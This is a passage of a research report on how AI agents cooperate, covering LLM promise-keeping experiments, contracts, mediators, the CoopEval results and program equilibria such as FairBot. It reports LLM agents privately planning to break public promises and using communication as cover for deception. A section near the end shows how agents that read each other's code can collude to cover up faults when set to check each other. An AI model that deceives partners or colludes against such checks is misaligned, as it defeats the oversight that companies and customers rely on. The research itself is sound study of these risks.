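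A second experiment let models make their own promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. The share of promises broken ranged from zero, for Claude Opus 4.6 in a game where the lowest effort determines everyone's reward, to 98.6 per cent, for Llama 4 Maverick in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Where models broke promises most often, over 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the private plan. In the one-shot experiment, most models' reasoning showed little sign that they were breaking a promise. The prompts may explain some of this difference, since only the second experiment asked agents to plan both their announcement and their move in private.

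An agent can break a promise without defecting. In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. If all order the cheap dish, each gets 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2, but any diner gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive dish. Groups of Llama agents broke their word 98.4 per cent of the time by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs about as often by doing the reverse, and earned 2 each. When Claude and GPT agents played together, both began by falsely announcing the cheap dish. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2. An agent that rates partners only on whether they keep their word could give the highest rating to a consistent defector.

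In mixed groups, agents also disagreed about what an announcement meant. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if they had committed themselves. Claude and GPT agents ordered the expensive dish anyway. A lone Llama agent earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62. Llama did even worse when it spoke after hearing everyone else. The gap lasted all ten rounds, but it was much smaller in the other games, where agents that ignore an announcement gain less from those that comply with it.

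Promises seem to be more useful when the receiver can respond to the particular agent that broke one. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people faced an AI or each other. Players honoured 94 to 98 per cent of promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) concludes that communication amplifies an LLM agent's existing disposition. Honest agents use it to signal what they intend, tolerate accidental defections and coordinate, while deceptive agents use it as cover. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperators stopped cooperating with deceivers, which died out. Deceivers benefited in public goods games, where nobody can exclude them from the common pot.

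## Contracts and mediators

An agent has little reason to trust a promise that a cheat would also make, but agents can make breaking a promise unprofitable. With a contract, they agree in advance on payments that depend on what each does, and someone enforces the payments. With a mediator, they hand the decision to a third party whose plan they all know. Either way, an agent needs to know less about its partner's intentions.

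### A contract on the running dilemma

Suppose both agents in the running dilemma sign a contract under which an agent that defects while its partner cooperates pays the partner 2. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. The better choice therefore no longer depends on the probability *p* that the partner cooperates, as it did in the stag hunt. If the payment is *t* instead of 2, cooperating is better by *t* − 1 for every value of *p*, so any payment above 1 is enough.

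It matters who receives the money. If the lone defector paid the 2 to a court, the lone cooperator would still get 0. Cooperating would then be worth 2*p* and defecting 1, so the agent would have to think its partner at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. The contract would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also arrives at a stag hunt when an outside party pays the agents as little as possible to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so the cheapest scheme does not remove an agent's doubt about its partner.

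An agent can sign a contract without trusting its partner if the contract takes effect only when both sign. If the partner refuses, the two play the original game, and the agent has lost nothing by signing.

### Delegating to a mediator

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) defines a game with a mediator as one in which each player chooses a move and also whether to delegate. The mediator then picks the moves of the players that delegated. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the delegator if only one does. The table gives the player's own payoff.

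| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. An agent should therefore delegate even if it thinks its partner is very unlikely to. No money changes hands, and neither agent can go back on its move afterwards. The incentive to delegate depends on the mediator cooperating only when both agents delegate. If it also cooperated for a lone delegator, each agent would do better by staying out and defecting.

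Mediators are harder to design for more than two agents. Suppose three agents have one coin each, and a common pot doubles whatever they put in and splits it equally. Each ends with 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If the mediator contributes the delegators' coins whenever at least two agents delegate, the third gets 2.33 by keeping its coin, and the two delegators get 1.33 each. The mediator could instead contribute only if all three delegate, but then a single holdout leaves everyone with 1. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two of three reinforcement learners delegated to a simple learned mediator, and the third exploited them by not delegating. A mediator trained under an extra constraint, meant to encourage agents to delegate, reached full cooperation.

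### Four kinds of mechanism compared

Tewolde and colleagues built *CoopEval* to compare contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation. They tested what they count as six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash without it. Every model played every other, three times in each combination, and they prompted each model to maximise its own points.

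The four games were the running dilemma, a three-player public goods game in which the pot grows by half, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

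With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round. One version showed a partner's own recent record, and a longer version added the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, each model proposed a mediator by stating what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegators. With contracts, each model proposed a contract by setting a payment to make or receive for each action. The players then marked every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most approvals won. After the vote, each player decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if all signed.

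In theory, all four kinds of mechanism are equally capable. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under each one, players can get the payoffs of any outcome they all prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. They can do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where each player's plan remains a best reply even after someone has deviated. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds, and reputation needs the longer records. In each proof, everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. Under the contract used in the proof, each player who complies receives a large sum from every other player, and these payments cancel out when everyone complies.

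The mechanisms performed very differently in the experiments. The table shows the percentage of the possible gain that the models achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games were calculated from the reported average payoffs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four | All four, after selection |
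|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, longer records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Because the models were asked to play selfishly, this baseline is not evidence of how they treat partners by default.

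The last column comes from a simulation of selection. The population starts with equal shares of the six models, and at each of 1,000 steps the shares of the better-scoring models grow. Without a mechanism, selection removes the more cooperative models and lowers everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that fail to use the arrangement, and cooperation becomes almost complete. Companies that choose their agents by results alone might therefore end up with defectors in one marketplace and cooperators in another, depending on each marketplace's rules. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation because the scores under that mechanism do not come from fixed pairings.

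The poor results for reputation are surprising, and several details conflict with the theory. The longer records, which the theorem requires, made cooperation rarer. A greater chance of further rounds should encourage cooperation, but when that chance rose from 0.7 to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma, the share of the gain that models achieved with the shorter records fell from 54 to 32 per cent. Models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly, and that a few defectors can spoil the records of everyone they meet. Gossip produced much more cooperation in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, so the poor results may be partly due to how *CoopEval* presented the records.

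A judge model, GPT-5.2, classified the reasons models gave for their moves. The most common reasons under every mechanism were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Models often cited trust in the partner, and ways to influence it, under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever with mediators and contracts. Under reputation, 58 per cent of explanations mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies. This is the pattern to expect if binding arrangements make intentions matter less, although a model's stated reasons may not have determined its move.

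In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

Contracts also shifted payoffs between the players. On the table's scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 under contracts, which is above the payoff for full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56. In the public goods game, Claude earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, though its results there varied enormously between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

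The ranking changed in a stag hunt added as a check. Full cooperation gave each player a payoff of 5, and the models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts, 4.71 with mediation, 4.79 with repetition and 4.96 with the shorter reputation records. An agent in a stag hunt only needs reassurance that the others will cooperate, and a reputation record can provide it. A contract adds complications that weaker models handled badly.

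### Who proposes the terms

The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists, but it does not exclude bad ones. If each agent expects the other to reject any contract and defect, neither gains by signing alone, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. This equilibrium is fragile because an agent loses nothing by signing.

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) removes the bad equilibria by letting one agent propose the contract. In the running dilemma, the proposer could offer the contract described above and ask for 0.9 in return. The other agent would get 1.1 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because the proposer can always do better by making such an offer. The paper proves that every subgame-perfect equilibrium then gives the highest possible total reward,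 if the agents can detect departures from the terms and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from. The drawback is that the proposer takes most of the gain, ending with 2.9 of the 4 points.

Reinforcement learners have trouble finding these equilibria by trial and error, because an agent that has not learned to play well under a contract has little reason to sign one. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024) introduces a training method for this problem and tests it in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources.

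Payments can also do harm if one side can commit to them without the other's consent. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) illustrate this in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* with two drivers heading for each other. If only the first swerves, it gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. Both get 0 if both swerve, and each loses 10 if neither does. The first driver binds itself to pay the second 20 if only the first swerves. This seemingly generous promise works as a threat, because the first driver will now do better by going straight whatever the second does. The second then has to swerve, and their total payoff falls from 3 to 2.

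Requiring both sides to accept a contract prevents this. Geffner and colleagues propose another safeguard, in which players commit to payments in small steps and any player can end the process after each step. No single step is large enough to be worth exploiting, as with small first deals between strangers. They prove that, apart from a few special cases, this process can achieve the highest possible total payoff, divided in any way that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium.

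Yocum (2024), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, extended contracts from reinforcement learning to agents built on language models. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let such agents negotiate their own terms. In their game, two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, and each gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. Each starts with chips of mostly one colour, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but without a contract the six models tested broke 32 per cent of these promises when they fell due. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen3-30B.

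When a judge model turned the negotiated terms into code that ran automatically, the pair's average reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player earned 68 per cent more than without a contract, while the stronger player had no significant gain. A different kind of contract, in which players traded points for reaching the goal, produced much less equal deals, and on those same boards 39 per cent of them gave points to only one side. Most of the results come from a single run per board.

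### What a contract can see and enforce

The contract on the running dilemma assumes that somebody always notices a defection. If a lone defector pays with probability *r*, the expected payment is 2*r*, and cooperating is better only if *r* is above 1/2. A larger payment can make up for poor detection, as long as the agent can afford it and honest agents rarely have to pay by mistake.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town in which agents built on Grok models could steal from, attack and intimidate each other. When victims could report a crime from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92 per cent of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42 per cent. If defections in the running dilemma were as hard to prove as crimes with only witnesses, a payment of 2 would be too small, and it would have to exceed about 2.4.

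Some important actions leave no trace, so a contract cannot reward them directly. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied agents that can check a fact for a teammate. An agent that checks gives up a reward of 0.35 and pays a fee. If the team succeeds, its two members divide a bonus of 1, and a contract can set each agent's share. An agent whose partner checks gains by checking too only if its share is at least 0.35 plus the fee. If the fee is 0.1, each agent needs 45 per cent of the bonus, which a contract can give to both. If the fee is 0.2, each needs 55 per cent, which is impossible, although both would be better off if both checked.

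Some models follow this calculation closely. In tests with a scripted partner, GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was just below the break-even point and always checked when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 also always checked just above that point, but it checked 15 per cent of the time just below it. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98 per cent of the cases where checking left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. A contract that leaves a gap in the incentives may therefore work with one partner and fail with another, so the agent still has to guess its partner's character.

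When actions are hidden, agents can agree to share earnings. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that contracts over actions are hard to specify and enforce, and studies agreements that only transfer rewards. In the running dilemma, suppose each agent gives its partner 40 per cent of its earnings. A lone defector then keeps 1.8 and a lone cooperator gets 1.2, so cooperating is again better whatever the partner does. Any share above a third would work. The agreement doesn't require anyone to define or detect defection, but someone must be able to see what each agent earned.

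The terms of a contract also have to cover what matters, and their wording can cause problems. Wyse and colleagues tried leaving the contract in ordinary language and having a judge model decide at each move whether it applied. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a contract in code. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. But agents with a contract in ordinary language proposed fewer further trades, often on the grounds that the contract already provided for them.

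The penalty for breach also has to suit the size of the deal. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents, each producing one of three goods and needing the other two. An agent could accept a trade and then deliver nothing. In one version of the market, agents could sign contracts with a fixed penalty of 6 for breach. This may be too small for large deals, because an agent that breaches keeps the goods it owed and may be able to trade each unit for one worth 3. If it owed more than two units, it could gain more than the penalty. Agents also had to negotiate and sign a contract for each deal, whereas in *CoopEval* one vote settled the terms for the whole game.

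Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements, including contracts and mediation, in a market to which they added up to 16 cheating agents. Mediation did best. They then repeatedly rewrote the cheating agents' prompts to make the agents more damaging. The most effective attack lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent, but trade continued. Contracts did better than mediation in *CoopEval*, so neither is clearly better so far, and the market study used only one model.

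A payment deters an agent only if the agent takes the cost into account. In the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated, one agent, whose prompt pushed it towards crime, committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes in the runs where crimes could be reported from anywhere. After a punishment, an offender typically committed another crime within about an hour of game time. A rule that blocked crimes before they took effect stopped all 341 attempts in 18 runs. A mediator has the same advantage over a contract, because an agent that has delegated to it can no longer make the harmful move.

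Both arrangements depend on whoever runs them. In another experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one host the system that enforced the rules. With an honest host, there were no crimes. A cheating host allowed 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind that record, and the agents had no means of attacking it, so the protocol still needs to be tested by someone trying to break it.

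The other organisations' agents did not protect themselves from the dishonest host. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. A company that sends an agent into someone else's marketplace should check for itself who enforces the contracts there, since its agent may not notice that the enforcer is cheating.

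## Agents that can read each other's code

Contracts and mediators depend on an enforcer, who may cheat. Two software agents may be able to cooperate without an enforcer by showing each other the code that will choose their moves. A human negotiator can describe her intentions, but nobody can inspect her decision-making to check them. Programs can be inspected because, as Tennenholtz pointed out in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

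### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In Tennenholtz's version of a game, each principal submits a program instead of a move. Each program reads the other's text, then outputs a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different one. Suppose both principals in the running dilemma submit this program: "If the partner's program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

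The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each principal gets 2. If one principal submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the principal that switched gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once and nobody fines a defector. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same program in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz extended the result to other games. Every player submits the same program, which contains the agreed moves and a punishment for each player. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment meant for that player. This threat lets players sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the running example, that minimum is 1. But a program that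 always defects is a best reply to another such program, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

The exact-copy program is fragile. If one company adds a comment or renames a variable, the texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though they follow the same rule. A company could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to examine each one in advance. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

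### Cooperating on a proof

Barasz and colleagues designed programs that reason about each other's behaviour instead of comparing their texts. One of these, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

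It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if the other provably does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Suppose that two companies have each written their own version, A and B. The argument has four steps:

1. From the code alone, the proof system can establish that A cooperates if there is a proof that B does, and that B cooperates if there is a proof that A does.
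2. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof about each of them. The system can therefore establish that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate.
3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true" can also prove *S*.
4. Let *S* be "A and B both cooperate". Step 2 meets the theorem's condition, so a proof of *S* exists. Each program finds it and cooperates.

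The outcome depends on FairBot needing a proof before it cooperates. Two programs that cooperate unless they find a proof that their partner will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds friendlier, because the same theorem guarantees a proof of defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that FairBot also exploits such programs.

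Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems. They can also cooperate if they stop searching at a maximum proof length, provided it is long enough. The searches still take a lot of computation. Duclaux and colleagues had to prove how such programs would play because running the searches was impractical. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the partner is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output.

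FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, which earns it 1 less than defecting would. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the partner would defect against a program that always defects. If the partner also searches for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the partner's search would fail, which requires the extra assumption that ordinary arithmetic contains no contradictions.

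### Cooperating on a simulation

A simpler approach is to run the partner's program and see what it does. But if each program runs the other, the simulations never end and neither program reaches a decision. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small probability *e* that the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the partner's response to it and copies that response.

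When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it copies that move. Both players therefore always cooperate. Each decision takes 1/*e* program runs on average, or 20 if *e* is 0.05.

In the running dilemma, a partner that always defects gets 3 when the program cooperates without looking and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 2*e*. Always cooperating earns it 2, so defecting is no better as long as *e* is at most 1/2. Cooperating only some of the time is no better either, because a partner that cooperates with probability *q* has an expected payoff of 1 + 2*e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*), which never exceeds 2 for these values of *e*.

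Oesterheld compares the program to a version of tit-for-tat in which the earlier rounds are only simulated. The table shows what each program earns in the dilemma used throughout this report.

| | Own copy | Rewritten version of itself | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Simulating program | 2 | 2 | 1 − *e* | 2 |

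Two companies' agents can cooperate even if the companies did not agree on a method beforehand. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot also cooperates with both if it requires its partner to defect against programs that always defect only with high probability, rather than with certainty. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

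Simulation is harder with three or more agents. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average. That is more than one whenever *e* is below 1/2, so the computation may never end. A program could instead simulate one of the others, chosen at random, but if agent 1 sees agent 2 defect in a simulation, it cannot tell whether agent 2 is cheating or punishing agent 3. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets a program simulate all the others and still stop. They proved that such programs can reach essentially all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's result, and that simulation-based programs cannot reach some of those outcomes without shared random numbers.

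### Language models as readers

For a long time, few programs could understand another program's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma with access to each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Language models can read code, though not perfectly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they also scrambled every other name. Models were less accurate on programs with random moves.

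The running dilemma gives an idea of how accurately agents must read each other's code. Suppose each of two agents cooperates if it judges from the other's code that the other is a reciprocator, and each judgement is correct with probability *a*. A reciprocator then expects a payoff of 1 + *a* against another reciprocator, while an agent that always defects expects 3 − 2*a* against a reciprocator. Reciprocating is better if *a* is above 2/3. At 88 per cent accuracy, the payoffs are 1.88 and 1.24.

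That margin may disappear when programs are written to deceive, because nobody wrote the benchmark's programs to mislead a reader. If readers recognise honest programs 88 per cent of the time, a program's author does better by defecting once they can disguise the program well enough to fool readers more than 44 per cent of the time. But the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably read code better.

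Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. The researchers prompted each agent either to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to deceive where that helped. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds with access to each other's code. Each agent could study its partner's last program before writing its next one. The researchers repeated this ten times and used two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the coin-collecting game in which Foerster and colleagues had tested LOLA.

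The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two types. When the researchers simulated competition between the types in the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximisers displaced both other types.

This is fairly weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The programs played ten rounds at a time, so they could reciprocate without reading each other's code. They inspected their partner's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. A dilemma played only once would have been a better test of code reading.

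In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) went further by making the partners' code an input to learning. A language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's policy as a program that responds to the partners' current code, guided by game scores and software tests. The method solved several coordination games and a foraging task on a grid. In these tasks, each agent mainly needs to know what the others will do, as in a stag hunt, so the results do not show whether reading code would stop an agent from defecting when it would gain by doing so.

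### Strategies written in plain language

If a language model interprets the program, the strategy can be written in ordinary prose. Glass tested this with nine strategies, each written as a short document. In each encounter, one player has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all, and its document can make that choice depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the first player's strategy required. Each strategy played both roles against every other strategy and against itself, which made 81 decisions.

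Each extra unit was worth less the more a player already had, so a player who shared lost only about a fifth of what the recipient gained. "Mirror", a strategy that shares with exactly those that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. The strategy that always shared came second to last with 48.1, and the one that always took came last with 40.4. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same pairs and agreed with the original decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, respectively.

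The second- and third-placed strategies took from each other, although both were willing to share with reciprocators. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who shares unconditionally, because unconditional sharing supports exploiters. "Chivalry" treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer, so it punishes "Cooperation coalition" for taking from such sharers. Two conditional cooperators can therefore read each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate if their principals disagree on how to treat third parties.

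A strategy written in prose can also leave outcomes undecided that code would have to specify. When Mirror meets its own copy, the text allows either both players to share or both to take. The judge chose sharing because reciprocal strategies are usually friendly. In a real encounter, each agent would probably use its own judge, and the two judges might decide differently. Glass's design also guaranteed that players did what their documents said, because the judge made every decision from the text.

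### When readable agents harm others

Cooperation between agents can harm others. Suppose a company has two agents check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Each agent gains by reporting, but both may do better if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means covering up faults. Selling agents that keep prices high are in a similar position. The agents' distrust of each other protects the company in the first case and customers in the second, and readable code may remove that distrust.

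Duclaux and colleagues studied how much the agents must know for this to happen. They took eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including FairBot under another name, and simulated populations in which better-scoring programs spread. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

The researchers then gave the programs only partial information. Each program received the probability that its partner was each of the eight programs, and it cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was high enough. More cautious programs required a higher total. The researchers defined transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that this information removed.

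Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and had information about how partners behaved, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated fully at 0.48. When they required only 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

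A company that wants its agents to check each other honestly may therefore have to hide much more than their source code. But the exact thresholds come from a library of eight small programs, and some of these thresholds depend on an assumption about an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

### What inspection leaves open

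The biggest obstacle is that most of an LLM agent's decision procedure lies in the parameters of a neural network rather than in readable code. Lin and colleagues point out that different parameters can produce the same behaviour, and that feeding one network's parameters into another is impractical and poorly defined. A partner could read the agent's system prompt, but how the agent responds to it depends on the network.

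A partner could simulate the agent instead, since simulation works even on programs that nobody can interpret. The partner would need a working copy of the agent, or at least access to one, and the agent's principal may refuse because the partner could use the copy to learn how much the principal is willing to pay. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing also fails if the agent can tell a test from a real deal.

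A language model can avoid both problems by writing a short program that only decides whether to cooperate, as Kimi K2 did in the experiments. The partner then needs to inspect only that program. This works for a choice between two labelled moves, but it is much harder for a promise such as "deliver good work", which no short program can carry out.

The partner also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run. Duclaux and colleagues proved that transparency doesn't help if each agent can secretly replace its program with one that makes any move the agent chooses. As long as principals don't choose their programs at random, the possible outcomes are then exactly the equilibria of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

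Imperfect checks can still help. Suppose a cheat in the running dilemma shows a reciprocal program but runs one that defects, and the partner discovers the swap in time with probability *v*. The cheat's expected payoff is 3(1 − *v*) + *v*, or 3 − 2*v*, while an honest agent gets 2, so cheating gains nothing on average if the partner discovers at least half of all swaps. The problem does not arise in Tennenholtz's setting, because one computer receives and runs both programs. Agents from rival companies would need such a computer, or a reliable way to certify what runs on their own computers. Whoever provided either one would be in much the same position as the host of a contract system.

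Finally, an agent's prompt, model or memory can change after the partner has inspected it. The agents could agree to freeze all three until the deal is complete, but then their principals could not correct mistakes. For example, a company that set its buying agent's spending limit too high could not lower it.

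## Cooperating with a partner that reasons alike

An agent cannot read its partner's neural network, but it may know that the partner runs on the same one. If two companies rent the same language model and give it similar instructions, the agents bargaining for them will be near copies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents without a common origin may also arrive separately at similar solutions to similar tasks. In either case, an agent can learn something about its partner by considering what it would do itself.

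### The argument about copies

Suppose an agent plays the running dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, and neither sees the other's move. The reasoning that leads the agent to its move should lead the copy to the same move. Both will then get 2 if they cooperate or 1 if they defect, so the agent seems to do better by cooperating. Neither agent needs a built-in rule about copies, as the exact-copy programs do.

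This argument belongs to evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Let *j* be the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *k* the probability that the partner cooperates if the agent defects. The expected payoff is 2*j* for cooperating and 1 + 2*k* for defecting, so cooperating is better when *j* − *k* is above 1/2. Against an exact copy, *j* is 1 and *k* is 0. The earlier analysis used a single probability *p* for both, so defecting always came out ahead by 1.

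Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning. They rank actions by their effects, and the agent's move has no effect on the copy's. Whether the copy cooperates or defects, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. In their view, someone who cooperates for evidential reasons is mistaking a symptom for a cause. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a test question about a gene that causes both heart attacks and late rising. Waking early would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but setting an alarm clock would not lower their risk of a heart attack.

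The comparison is weaker for copies because the gene acts whatever the person decides, whereas both copies' moves result from the kind of reasoning the agent is now carrying out. Kundu and colleagues add that the argument long seemed a curiosity because people and firms decide separately, while two AI agents may use the same module to decide. But a causal theorist can accept all this and still expect both copies to defect, since their similarity implies only that their moves will match.

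The dispute is older than AI agents. In the 1970s, Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected the player to take just the box and leave a smaller, visible sum. Whatever the box contains, taking both yields more than taking the box alone, but people who take both usually find the box empty.

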